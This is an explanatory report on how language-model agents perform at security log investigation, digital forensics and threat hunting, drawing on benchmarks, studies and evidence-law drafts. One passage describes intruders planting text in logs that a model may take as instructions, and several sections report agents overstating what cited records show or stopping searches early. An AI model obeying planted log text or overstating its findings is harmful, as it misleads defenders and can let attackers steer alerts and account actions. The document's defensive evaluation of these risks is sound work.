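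In one run on the APT27 attack, the agent searched for web access logs, which were no longer there. It failed to switch to the endpoint logs, which still contained both records showing that w3wp.exe had created error2.aspx, and it never found those records. Empty searches also misled agents in triage.

GPT-5.6 Sol handled missing logs much better in the Spyder case. It had only network logs, and when its searches for the two leads from other sources returned nothing, it did not treat this as proof that those leads were false. From the third lead, it found that a computer had exchanged data with the attacker's site and downloaded two files. It did not claim that the computer had run them, because it had no process records. It also found two program files in the network logs, traced them to another computer that was downloading Citrix software, and left them out.

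### Answering questions and investigating freely

In APTInvestBench, the agent has to decide for itself what belongs to the attack. Other tests give it more help, such as *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026), in which it answers questions. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, staged eight attacks in a fictional company's cloud systems and collected 57 tables of logs and alerts. They then drew a graph linking each alert to the accounts, computers and addresses it mentioned. For each question, they picked two alerts, described the first to the agent and asked about something connected to the second. An agent might have to find a user's ID in one table and use it to look up the same user's security identifier in another.

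The graph supplies both the right answer and the steps towards it, so the researchers can give partial credit. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the result of the last step before the solution, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on, and the credits for each step are added together. On 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582, and GPT-4o, an older model, averaged 0.293. Because these averages include partial credit, 0.606 does not mean that Claude answered 61% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 date from late 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

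The scores also depend on alerts that other security software had already raised. In a separate test with GPT-4o, removing the alert tables lowered the average score from 0.260 to 0.213, while keeping only those tables raised it to 0.459. This is partly because the researchers built the questions from alerts, but an agent would still have less to follow in a real intrusion that set off few alerts.

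An agent given a question knows that there is something to find, what kind of thing it is, and when it can stop looking. Wu and colleagues note that their questions often mention the time as well. An investigator with a suspicious web request knows none of this. There may be no attack, or five more compromised computers that nobody has asked about. Tsegai and colleagues point out that answering an investigation question also differs from triage. An agent could answer a question about an address correctly without recognising that the address belonged to an attacker.

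Question-answering tests are easy to mark, and hundreds of questions give a steadier average than 61 actions. Before marking an open investigation, someone has to decide what a complete account would contain and which evidence counts. A high score on the questions is good evidence that an agent can find information in a log database, but weaker evidence that it can establish the scope of an intrusion.

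*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested models without requiring them to search. Its benchmark, AuditBench, appeared in June 2026 and has 51 scenarios of attacks and harmless activity. The researchers gave each model operating-system logs, split into pieces small enough for it to read. The model had to say whether there was an attack, or find one of three things: a way for the intruder to return, data theft, or lateral movement (an intruder moving from one computer to another).

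The five models, all from 2025, were worst at detecting lateral movement. The part of the benchmark drawn from a public US defence research dataset contained 19 instances. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most, 7, but wrongly reported 30 other log lines. GPT-5 found 1 and wrongly reported 3. This is worrying because investigators need to know where the intruder went next to establish the scope of an intrusion. However, the models could not run searches, so they could not check what had happened on the receiving computer.

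Some models also raised far too many false alarms. When asked whether there was an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 116 of 145 harmless log excerpts malicious, compared with 12 for GPT-5. Unusual file names and bursts of activity often triggered these errors. In the same dataset, GPT-5 found both instances of data theft and reported no false ones. When models found a real attack, they usually explained it accurately. Anand and colleagues advise against using the benchmark to rank models, since changing the prompt could help one model and hurt another.

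*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether agents can search for evidence and then put the attacker's steps in order. Order matters because a password stolen before a break-in may explain how the intruder got in, while one stolen afterwards is part of the damage. The benchmark has 69 cases, including versions of all eight attacks from ExCyTIn-Bench. The best setup got 39.6% of 849 steps right under a strict measure, which required the agent to see the evidence for a step, use it fully and place the step correctly.

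Smaller models often saw the evidence but left it out of their account, while larger ones more often used it but put the steps in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 saw 85% of the relevant evidence on average and cited 62%. In APTInvestBench, which has different attacks and counts actions instead of records, the model found evidence for 58% of recoverable actions and cited it for 41%. Two separate research groups found this gap between finding evidence and citing it, so it is probably not caused by just one scoring system.

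Allowing the model GLM-5.2 to take more than 15 turns brought in more evidence, but the agent left as much evidence unused and the ordering became less reliable. A stricter procedure from Liu and colleagues helped more. It made the agent keep a running account of the attack, attach records to every step and search again when a step had no support. On 12 cases, the share of evidence that the agent saw but left out was 5%, compared with 31% without the procedure. The agent found slightly less evidence overall, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for an account that a reviewer can check.

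### Records an intruder can delete or write

Records can be missing because nobody collected them, because they expired, or because an intruder deleted them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 US government advisory that describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, selectively deleting logs to hide its activity. Selective deletion is harder to notice than a missing log because the source still returns results.

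Their benchmark includes logs from which they removed every combination of records that could prove one chosen action. Of the 28 MiniMax-M3 reports they examined on these logs, 21 did not mention the action, but neither did 18 of 28 matching reports on logs that still contained the evidence. An action's absence from a report is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen, and no evidence that the agent noticed a gap in the logs.

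Intruders also write some of what an agent reads, such as the names of files they create and the contents of requests they send to a web server. An intruder who controls a computer may be able to add false records to its logs, for example to make an innocent employee's account look responsible.

False records can deceive human investigators too, but a language model can also mistake log entries for instructions, because it receives both as text. An intruder who plants text in a log might therefore influence what the model searches for or concludes. This may lead to a misleading report, and if the model can also close alerts or disable accounts, the intruder may be able to influence those actions.

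These benchmarks provide little evidence of how agents handle this. APTInvestBench tests deleted records but not planted ones, and Anand and colleagues say they did not test attacks designed to evade language models. Agents may perform worse than they did in these tests when an intruder expects an AI to read the logs.

Copying records promptly to a system the intruder can't reach protects them from later deletion, but doesn't help if they were false when the computer wrote them. It also helps to compare records from sources the intruder would have to compromise separately. In the APT27 case, both the computer's own records and the network monitor showed a connection by thinprobe.exe. An intruder who controlled only the web server could perhaps have altered the computer's records, but probably not the network monitor's.

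### What to ask of a report

A reviewer should first identify the records that support each claim, then read them. GPT-6 Astra's APT27 report described 17 activities and cited 39 records, few enough for an analyst to read them all. The records must support the specific claim, not just concern the right computer or file. For the claim that w3wp.exe created error2.aspx, the reviewer needs to see both that the file was created and that the process identifier belongs to w3wp.exe.

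A report can also cite genuine attack records but claim more than they show. Wang and colleagues found one report that said a program made contact every ten minutes, although the two connections it cited were about 75 minutes apart. In another case, the cited record showed that someone had scheduled a task, but not that the task had run. The reviewer should ask the agent to separate what the records show from what the agent infers, and to list the inferences as hypotheses.

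Filtering claims by the agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this check. When the researchers discarded all claims with a stated confidence below 90%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reports lost more than half of the attacker's actions they had supported. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports lost only 7%, but they kept all their citations of harmless records.

The reviewer also needs to know which sources were missing. The report should list the logs the agent could search, the period each one covered, and any computers that sent no records or stopped sending them. An unexplained gap in the records from a compromised computer deserves its own investigation. Network logs rarely show whether anyone ran a downloaded file, so a report of "no sign" of it based on those logs is not a reason to consider the computer clean.

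Even a careful check of the citations won't reveal actions that the agent left out of its report. To find those, the reviewer needs the agent's search history, including records that its searches returned but the report didn't use. An ordinary program could pick out the unused records that share a process, account or address with the report's findings. In the Spyder case that MiniMax-M3 investigated, this would probably have found the evidence for the five missing actions, since one search for the attacker's domain had already returned it.

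## Forensic triage and examination: evidence that others must be able to check

Central logs may show that the payroll clerk's account connected to a file server and how much data crossed the network. But someone has to examine the server itself to learn which files the intruder opened or whether a hidden program is still running. This is digital forensics, the recovery and interpretation of traces from computers, phones and other devices.

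An analyst who runs a bad search in a SIEM can run another, but a mistake in examining a device is harder to undo, because the device's contents change while it runs and the examiner can change them by opening a file or switching the device off. People outside the team may also have to rely on the result, such as a court, an insurer deciding on a claim, or a regulator asking whose data the intruder took. They may send their own examiner, who needs to start from the same evidence and check every step. A talk at Blue Team Con (2026), a conference for defenders, warned that an invented entry in a timeline can mean an organisation "remediates a fiction" while the real intruder stays in the network.

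### From the device to the report

Forensic work starts with triage, in which the team decides which devices and traces to collect and examine first. It has to choose because a full examination of one computer can take days, and the clerk's account may have touched a laptop, a phone, the file server and forty other computers. A policy can name systems that the team must always collect, and the law limits what it may take (the clerk's private phone, for example). Otherwise the team ranks devices and traces by judging where the intruder probably went, which traces will vanish soonest and which machines the business needs back.

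The examiner then captures the most short-lived data first, which is close to a fixed rule. A computer's memory holds its running programs, its open network connections and sometimes the keys to encrypted files, and nearly all of this disappears when the power goes off. Data on disk lasts longer, and backups last longer still. But the capture program has to run in the same memory and overwrites a little of it. Someone also has to decide whether to leave the server running for the capture, since the intruder may be deleting files in the meantime. Restarting a phone may make its data unreadable, and leaving it connected may let it receive a command to erase itself, so examiners usually keep it powered and block its radio signals.

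Copying the disk leaves the least room for judgment. The examiner connects it through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the disk but not change it. Software copies the whole disk, including the remains of deleted files, and calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the copy's contents. Changing a single character in the copy would produce a different hash, so anyone can later recalculate it and confirm that nobody has altered the copy. The examiner also records who held the evidence and when.

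A matching hash cannot show what the intruder did to the disk before the examiner arrived. It also offers less protection for memory, because a running computer keeps changing its memory during the capture. A second capture would never match the first, so nobody can check the first capture against the original.

In the examination that follows, established tools turn the copy into lists of files, visited websites and programs that ran. The same version of a tool should produce the same list from the same copy, whoever runs it. The examiner decides which of the thousands of entries to open and when to stop looking.

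Interpretation depends most on judgment. Suppose the disk records 02:51 as the creation time of a file called customers.zip. The server's clock may have been wrong, the tool may have displayed the time in another time zone, or the intruder may have altered it. Even a correct time does not show who was using the account. Horsman (2022) says in *Forming an investigative opinion in digital forensics* that an examiner needs the relevant knowledge, experience and insight to determine what a trace means for a case.

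Finally, the examiner writes a report. Checklists can specify what the report must contain, and Sunde, a police superintendent and researcher, found that checklists influence the content and quality of forensic reports. The examiner still must decide how firmly to word each conclusion and may have to defend that wording. UK Government Security expects its experienced examiners to do so "under scrutiny" and to testify as expert witnesses if required.

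An outside reviewer needs a record of what the examiner did, because a written procedure doesn't prove that anyone followed it. *Turning Big Data into Digital Forensics Evidence* (Rappert et al.) describes discrepancies between the formal arrangements for handling data and the everyday conditions in which examiners produce evidence.

### How far examiners agree

Relying on experts to choose, examine and interpret evidence assumes that two competent experts would find much the same things. In 2021, Sunde and Itiel Dror, who studies cognitive bias, published an experiment that tested this assumption. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, they gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, from a case about leaked confidential information. The file was 3 gigabytes, and The Justice Gap reports that the examiners had four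 to five hours to analyse it and write a report.

The researchers had picked out 11 traces in the file, such as emails, documents and chats. Some were harder to find than others, but none was complex. Nobody found all 11. About two-thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, 26% found four or fewer, and the remaining 8% found nine or ten.

The examiners also received different background information:

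- One group learned that the suspect had confessed.
- A second group learned that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, a weak hint of guilt.
- A third group received information that suggested innocence.
- A control group received only the basic scenario.

The group with the hint of innocence found the fewest traces, and the group with the weak hint of guilt found significantly more. The confession made very little difference compared with the control group. Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* oversimplifies this as examiners finding more when they believe the suspect is guilty. Each group had only about 13 people, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

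Examiners disagreed even when they had the same background information. Sunde and Dror measured agreement with a coefficient on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0.667 counts as inadequate. The highest score for any group was 0.51 on which traces the examiners noticed. Agreement was also low on what the traces meant and on the final conclusions.

The conditions were harder than in a well-run laboratory. Bastian notes that the examiners could not consult colleagues, and they would probably have found more with more time. But everyone had the same time limit, so it doesn't explain the differences between the groups.

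The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that expertise makes examiners reliable. A qualified examiner can miss several simple traces, and a second may miss different ones. If two examiners each independently found 7 of the 11 traces, on average they would have four or five in common and find nine or ten in total. An independent second examination, by a person or a tool, therefore adds a lot. One examiner's report is also a poor standard for testing a tool.

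Even if examiners agreed, their findings could still be wrong. Bastian distinguishes reliability (consistency) from validity (correctness). If a forensic program misreads a time zone, every examiner who trusts it will report the same wrong time.

Sunde and Dror recommend withholding information that the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession, and testing examiners with fake cases mixed into their ordinary work. Incident responders can't withhold all context, because an examiner may need a change ticket to tell an administrator's actions from an intruder's. But they can let the examiner list the traces before reading about the suspicions.

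An agent's instructions are background information too, and a sentence like "we think the clerk did it" might sway a language model. This is easier to test with an agent than with a person, who can't forget the sentence after reading it. A team can run the agent several times on the same copy of the evidence, with and without the sentence, and compare the findings.

### Language models as operators of forensic tools

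Most of the new agents run existing forensic software. SANS, which trains security professionals, distributes the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of forensic tools that is downloaded roughly 60,000 times a year. Protocol SIFT is an experimental addition that connects Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, to more than 200 forensic tools. The agent chooses a tool, runs it and reads the output. *Introducing Protocol SIFT* reports testing it with more than 40 students and says that it is "not a finished product". SANS presents Protocol SIFT as a way to speed up trained responders.

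The model can make many mistakes when it reads the output, which may run to 50,000 lines. A blogger who built an agent of this kind, vinayvobbili, gives three examples: the model may report a .ru domain as a .com domain, change the network address 185.220.101.5 to 185.220.101.50, or identify PowerShell, a standard Windows program that intruders often misuse, as the malware. A team that blocked the wrong address would leave the attacker connected.

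The blogger's remedy is to have an ordinary program, instead of the model, extract the domains, addresses and file names from the text. This should prevent the first two errors but would not prevent the third, because the model could still misjudge what "powershell.exe" means even if the program extracted the name correctly.

SANS also ran a competition for forensic agents called Find Evil!. According to SANS, the third-placed agent, Camel, can trace its findings to the exact scripts and commands that produced them. The fourth-placed agent, FindEvil, has code that blocks any attempt to alter the evidence, which is safer than an instruction that the model might ignore. FindEvil achieved 98.6% recall on a test with 552 attacks, missing about eight. But recall doesn't measure false findings, and one of those in a forensic report may lead to a false accusation. SANS is installing the first- and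 second-placed agents on the SIFT Workstation, so many examiners will soon have a forensic agent without looking for one.

Cyber Triage, a company that sells forensic software, held a similar competition in 2026. The company could not tell how much entrants had relied on established tools rather than on programs a model had just written for them, which need more verification. One team, Flip Forensics, put the name of a nonexistent file into the model's instructions. The file's name appeared in the model's answer but not in the timeline. This result is partly reassuring, though it comes from a single trial. Other teams could easily repeat the test with their own tools.

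Competitions show what builders can do, but they provide little evidence of how often the agents make mistakes on ordinary cases. *From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026), a SANS study of agents for forensic triage, notes that it is still uncertain how useful language models are for this work, and that an investigation usually needs more than a static summary.

### Reverse engineering with an assistant

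A larger experiment measured what happens when people and language models share the difficult forensic task of reverse engineering. An examiner who finds an unknown program on a disk has to work out what it does from a file that contains only machine instructions, usually without the programmer's original names and comments. A tool called a decompiler turns these instructions into a rough version of the readable source code, but the functions (the program's building blocks) have meaningless names.

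In *Decompiling the Synergy* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues recruited 24 self-described experts, with an average of six years' experience, and 24 self-described novices, with an average of two. Each participant studied two programs of similar difficulty, both with 26 functions and between 400 and 500 lines of code. For one program, chosen at random, the decompiler included a language model that could summarise functions, suggest names, look for security flaws and answer questions. Participants could read the programs but not run them.

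Both programs protected a secret file, and participants had to explain in writing how someone could reach it. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. Basque and colleagues then divided each score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding.

With the model's help, the novices' rate rose from about 0.04 points a minute to 0.07 (a 98% gain before rounding), which left no significant difference between them and the experts. The experts' rate hardly changed. They spent much less time on four functions that used well-known methods, such as a standard form of encryption, but much more on two custom-designed functions. In malware, the custom-designed parts are often what an examiner most needs to explain.

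The novices' gain does not make them interchangeable with experts. Because the rate depends on speed, a quick partial answer can score higher than a slow complete one. Over all sessions, with and without the model, novices averaged 3.1 points out of 8 and experts 4.8. The novices' results with the model also varied widely. Novices made up five of the ten participants with the highest rates and nine of the ten with the lowest. A manager who saw only the average might assign a case that needed an expert to a novice with an AI assistant.

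The model also misled some people. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, split evenly between people with and without the model. But only people with the model described things that did not exist. Three of them reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write beyond the memory set aside for it, after the model had suggested one. The suggestions concerned three different functions, and each person spent more than three times as long as average on the function in question. The researchers say such false suggestions harmed experts too.

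People who more often asked the model to look for flaws scored lower. Those who were already stuck may have been more likely to ask, so this doesn't prove that the feature hurt them.

How people used the model seems to have mattered more than how often they used it. Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but names inserted directly by the model were not associated with better understanding. Asking the model for a summary and then choosing a name was also associated with a higher rate of understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes the analyst commit to an idea of what the code does. If so, an assistant that fills in every name may tidy the file without helping its user understand it.

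The experiment used only models from 2024 or earlier. Current models would probably invent fewer flaws and explain unusual code better, but it is unclear whether experts would now gain as much as novices did.

### Answers that nobody can repeat

Suppose an agent reports that the intruder sent customers.zip to an outside server at 02:53, and the insurer's examiner asks for the basis of that finding. If the only answer is that the model read the copy of the server's memory and concluded this, the examiner can check only the model, which may give a different answer when asked again. The vendor may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time a dispute reaches court. The confident wording of the first answer doesn't help, because a model can describe an invented connection as fluently as a real one.

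Most of this problem goes away if the report relies on the records the agent found. The agent can give each record's location in a copy whose hash anyone can verify, and name the program and version that extracted it. The insurer's examiner can then extract the same record without using a language model. It doesn't matter whether the agent would find the record again, just as it doesn't matter whether a human examiner found it by luck.

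Claims that something did not happen, such as that no customer data left the server, remain difficult to check. As with log searches, the reader needs the agent's full search history. Interpretations, such as that two programs came from the same author, are also difficult to check. Another examiner can weigh the reasons if they are in the report, but a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

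A record of the model's version, its instructions, every command and every result lets others audit the work, even if they can't reproduce it. They can also see whether the agent wrote anything to the evidence.

Sunde and Dror's experiment showed that human examiners do not give repeatable answers either. But an examiner, unlike a model, can answer a lawyer's questions under oath about what they looked at and why they rejected other explanations.

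### What courts require

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever presents an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. This rule covers an examiner who testifies after using an agent. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), says that such experts must demonstrate the reliability of any AI tools they rely on.

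Rule 702 does not clearly cover non-experts who testify about an AI agent's findings. An office manager, for example, could run an agent on the clerk's laptop and tell the court what it found without knowing anything about how it works.

A committee of judges and lawyers proposed to close the gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

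In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) did not recommend adopting the rule, but published a new draft. The draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would also ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate.

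Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. Judges should also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable, although studies showing a low error rate could make up for the missing explanation.

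The draft may never become law. Bloomberg Law calculated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*). The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

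Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements made by an AI. The rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them outside court, and courts would use its existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The committee had thought the rule a poor fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to question the speaker in court, which is impossible with an AI.

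The committee is also working on a rule about deepfakes, meaning evidence fabricated with AI. Under its draft, a party that calls an item fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee thinks the rule is unnecessary for now, since only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the issue. Disputes over forged logs could raise the same question of authenticity, and a matching hash would not settle it.

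Other courts may act sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported in early November that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text that month.

An examiner working on a case today can't know which of these rules will apply when the case comes to court. The questions in draft Rule 707 are still a sensible guide to what to keep, because an opposing lawyer can already put most of them to an expert under Rule 702. If the examiner doesn't save the agent's commands and results at the time, they may be impossible to recover.

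## Threat hunting: searching without an alert

Threat hunting means searching for intruders whom no alert has revealed. Organisations do it because detection rules miss attacks, such as the four at the supercomputing centre that no network alert pointed to. Triage starts from an alert and investigation from a lead, but a hunter starts with neither. The hunter doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has no signal that the search is complete.

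### A hunt for stolen credentials

A hypothetical company has 40 service accounts, which programs use to log in to servers automatically. An intruder who steals one account's password can move around the network and look like routine software.

The hunter begins with a hypothesis, a specific guess about what an intruder might be doing. In this case, the hypothesis is that someone has stolen a service account's password and is using it from a computer the account doesn't normally use. "Somebody has broken in" would be too vague for the hunter to know which records to look for. Many hunters take ideas from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It groups the methods by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim, such as stealing credentials or moving to another computer.

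Next, the hunter chooses the data. This hunt needs every successful login by the 40 accounts, with the time, the computer it came from and the server it reached. The hunter asks for 90 days of records, checks whether they are complete, and finds that two servers do not forward their login records. The hunt cannot cover those servers until someone fixes that.

The hunter then has to learn what is normal in this company. They list every combination of account, computer and server from the first 60 days. The backup account, for example, logs in to 300 servers every night, always from the same two machines. Nobody could know this from general knowledge of attacks.

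The query asks for combinations that appear in the last 30 days but not in the first 60. It returns 212.

Judging these takes most of the time. A change ticket explains 180 of them, because the company moved a group of servers that month. A new monitoring program accounts for 25. Another 6 come from an administrator who borrowed a service account to test something, which breaks the company's policy but isn't an attack. In the last one, the backup account logged in to the finance server from a marketing employee's laptop at 13:20 on a Tuesday, and nobody can explain why. On the laptop, the hunter finds an unknown program that has read the part of memory where Windows keeps login credentials, then passes the case to the incident handlers.

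Finally, the hunter turns the finding into a detection rule that raises an alert whenever the backup account logs in from any machine except its usual two. In the 90 days of old records, the rule matches only this login. The SIEM can now run the rule continuously.

### How hunters decide what is odd

Real hunts are less orderly. Badva, Ramokapane and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Hunter-Gatherers*, interviewed 22 experienced hunters in eight countries. Seventeen started from a scenario, as in the example. Seven started from outside intelligence, such as a file name or network address linked to a known attacker. Six hunted at random, following a hunch or rechecking old logs that had seemed harmless. Many combined these methods, and hunters often went back partway through for more data or a new hypothesis.

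Several hunters described recognition as a feeling that something didn't look right. They then checked that feeling by asking colleagues, searching their notes on past incidents and looking up addresses in outside services. *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), which observed hunters during their sessions, likewise describes them building a mental model of the situation and refining it as they go.

The interviews also show how much a hunter depends on other people's knowledge. One team built a rule to block the Windows program PowerShell, and the rule sometimes flagged it. When the team asked, people said nobody was using PowerShell, but a senior administrator was. Another hunter recalled dozens of cases in which records had looked harmless until the person responsible for the system pointed out something that should never happen there. In those cases, the hunter had the security expertise but lacked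 a local fact. This is one of the things people mean when they say a task has no rules, but an agent could get the fact by asking the same person.

Badva and colleagues conclude from interviews that tools alone cannot fully replicate hunters' intuition, creativity and strategic thinking. That may be right, but interviews can't establish it. The researchers recorded what hunters said about their work. They did not measure how often hunters found or missed an intruder, or compare hunters with a tool.

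### When a hunt finds nothing

A hunt may find nothing because there is no intruder. It may also find nothing because the hypothesis was wrong, the records were incomplete, the query was badly written or the hunter mistook an attack for routine work. Badva and colleagues interviewed 22 hunters, one of whom called missed attacks "a silent killer". Half of the 22 complained of incomplete or poor data, and one described expecting 30 days of logs and finding seven.

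Even a careful hunt can fail in this way. If the intruder in the example had been using the marketing laptop for the whole 90 days, the hunter would have listed that combination as normal, and the query would not have returned it.

As in triage, the value of an empty result depends on how likely the search was to find an intruder. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an intruder is doing what the hypothesis describes. An empty result lowers this to about 1% if the search would find such an intruder 80% of the time, but only to about 4% if it would find one 20% of the time. The hunter usually doesn't know how often their search would succeed. One way to test it is to have a colleague log in with a service account from the wrong laptop and see whether the query returns that login.

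Hunters also learn little from an empty hunt because, like analysts who close alerts, they rarely hear what they missed.

In triage, an agent that wrongly closes an alert removes something that might have led an analyst to the attack. But if an agent's hunt misses an intruder, the organisation is no worse off than if nobody had hunted, as long as managers don't treat the empty result as proof of safety or cancel other hunts because of it. A mediocre agent can therefore be worth running in addition to other hunts, if its false leads don't take up too much of the hunters' time. The agent should report which records and period each hunt covered and which queries it ran. Software can log these details automatically.

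### The Cyber Defense Benchmark

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) tested how well agents hunt without guided questions or hints about where to look. The researchers used a simulator to combine recordings of 106 attack procedures from a public collection into campaigns, shifting the times and disguising the names. In each hunt, the agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. It had to write its own queries and submit the exact time of every malicious event. To pass, it had to find at least half of the malicious events under every ATT&CK tactic, which the researchers regard as the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised.

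None of the five models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it correctly flagged only 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached the 50% mark on 5 of 13 tactics. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 did not reach that mark on any tactic.

Kumar is the chief executive of Simbian, which built the benchmark. Simbian says in its press release that the same model detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic, which seems to contradict the 3.8%. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Opus 4.6 had a coverage score of 0.46 and found 4.49% of malicious events, based on more than 880 runs with 11 models. The 3.8% and 4.49% are probably the same measure taken from different sets of runs, while the 46% measures something else.

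The most likely explanation is that the 46% is an average over tactics, which counts each tactic equally regardless of how many events it has. Suppose an attack leaves 1,000 events under one tactic and 10 under another. An agent that finds 10 of the first (1%) and 9 of the second (90%) finds 1.9% of all events, but its average per tactic is 45.5%.

If so, the 3.8% makes the model look worse than it would be in practice, because a hunter who finds one of 1,000 similar records can search for the rest. But an average of 46% is also poor, and it hides large gaps, since Simbian reports that every model effectively missed entire categories of attack. Neither figure counts the harmless events an agent flagged, which determine how much work it would create for people.

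According to Black Hat MEA, the agents could make up to 50 queries, but some stopped early because they treated the search as complete. The agents in ALERT-BENCH had a similar weakness, closing alerts after searches that found nothing. Runs cost about $18 on average with Opus 4.6 and 19 cents with Gemini 3 Flash, which found about a third as many malicious events.

Simbian has a commercial interest in these results because it sells agents for threat hunting. It argues that a model needs a "harness", software that supplies context and structures the investigation. The benchmark ran the models in a simple loop without a harness, so it supports Simbian's case for buying more than a model. Simbian also says it has reached 95% accuracy with customers by following some of these techniques, but it gives no missed-attack rate.

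A bigger problem is that the researchers derived the answer key from detection rules written in Sigma, an open format that engineers can translate for different SIEMs. A SIEM running those rules would presumably get a nearly perfect score. An agent would probably get no credit for noticing a real trace of the attack that no rule matched. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can rediscover what existing rules describe, although the purpose of hunting is to find what they miss.

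The models tested are also old by now, so the 3.8% is a poor guide to what current models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better in APTInvestBench, although it had three leads to start from. Still, MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* lists Opus 4.7 among the 11 models, so one newer version had already failed to beat its predecessor.

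### Hunts that an agent could lead

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an argument for letting AI lead some hunts. Its author's widely used 2015 definition of threat hunting put a person in charge and let machines assist. The author now thinks the essential part was always the reasoning, which only people could do at the time. Because AI can now reason, though perhaps not as well as a good analyst, the author argues that hunting should mean any "reasoning-driven" search for incidents that automated detection missed. The author also argues that there is now too much data, and attacks move too fast, for any number of people to keep up.

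Cisco Talos attaches conditions to this:

- **Narrow hunts:** The team chooses hunts with a fairly clear procedure but some ambiguity left to resolve. Without any ambiguity, a SIEM rule would do. A good place to start is with hunts the team has run before but never managed to automate fully.
- **Limited access:** The agent gets no more access than the most junior hunter, and the team can audit its actions and revoke its access. The team decides in advance what the agent may do alone.
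- **Gradual independence:** The agent begins as an adviser, then becomes an assistant, and only later carries out narrowly defined tasks itself.

People would still decide what is worth hunting for and invent new ways to look for it. The author's reason is that a model's training data can't include attacker behaviour that nobody has seen. This is a weak reason, because a human hunter hasn't seen that behaviour either. An agent also doesn't need to know an attacker's method to notice that a backup account has logged in from the wrong laptop. Models can also find things that people have missed. MSSP Alert mentions that Claude Mythos Preview has identified decades-old software flaws.

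There are better reasons to leave the choice of hunts to people. The intrusion that would hurt an organisation most depends on its business, and someone has to be accountable for the hunts it didn't run. Cisco Talos also warns that teams that rely on AI for ideas may settle on familiar ones. Students in Pekaric and colleagues' experiment gave more similar answers when they used language models, and hunters who all consult the same model might likewise miss what it leaves out.

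The author worries more about deception than about planted instructions. Attackers lie constantly, whether or not they expect an AI to read the logs, and models tend to take what they read at face value. In the example, the login record correctly shows that someone used the backup account's password, but the intruder has deceived any reader who concludes that the backup program logged in. An agent needs to compare the record with what the account normally does.

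Cisco Talos supports its proposal with an argument rather than measurements, and the Cyber Defense Benchmark doesn't refute it. The benchmark's instructions to the agent were close to "find whatever is there", an assignment the author wouldn't give to most human hunters. A fairer test would give agents and human hunters the same narrow hunt, such as the one for stolen service accounts, and plant an intruder in only some of the logs.

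### Giving the model a standard workflow

If narrow hunts suit agents because their procedure is clear, a written procedure should help. Meng, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) with CYBERTEAM, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It divides the work into 30 tasks, from identifying the attacker to recommending a response, and orders them so that later tasks use earlier results. For each task, the model gets suitable operations from a set of nine, such as extracting names from a text or looking up relevant documents. The model still chooses which tasks to do at each stage.

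The researchers compared this workflow with open-ended prompts, which gave the model worked examples or told it to think step by step. With GPT-5.1, the workflow beat the best open-ended prompt on all five response tasks. The gain was about 2 percentage points for recommending playbooks and 11 for writing code to fix a flaw. It was more than 20% for reconstructing the order of events, where each step depends on earlier ones.

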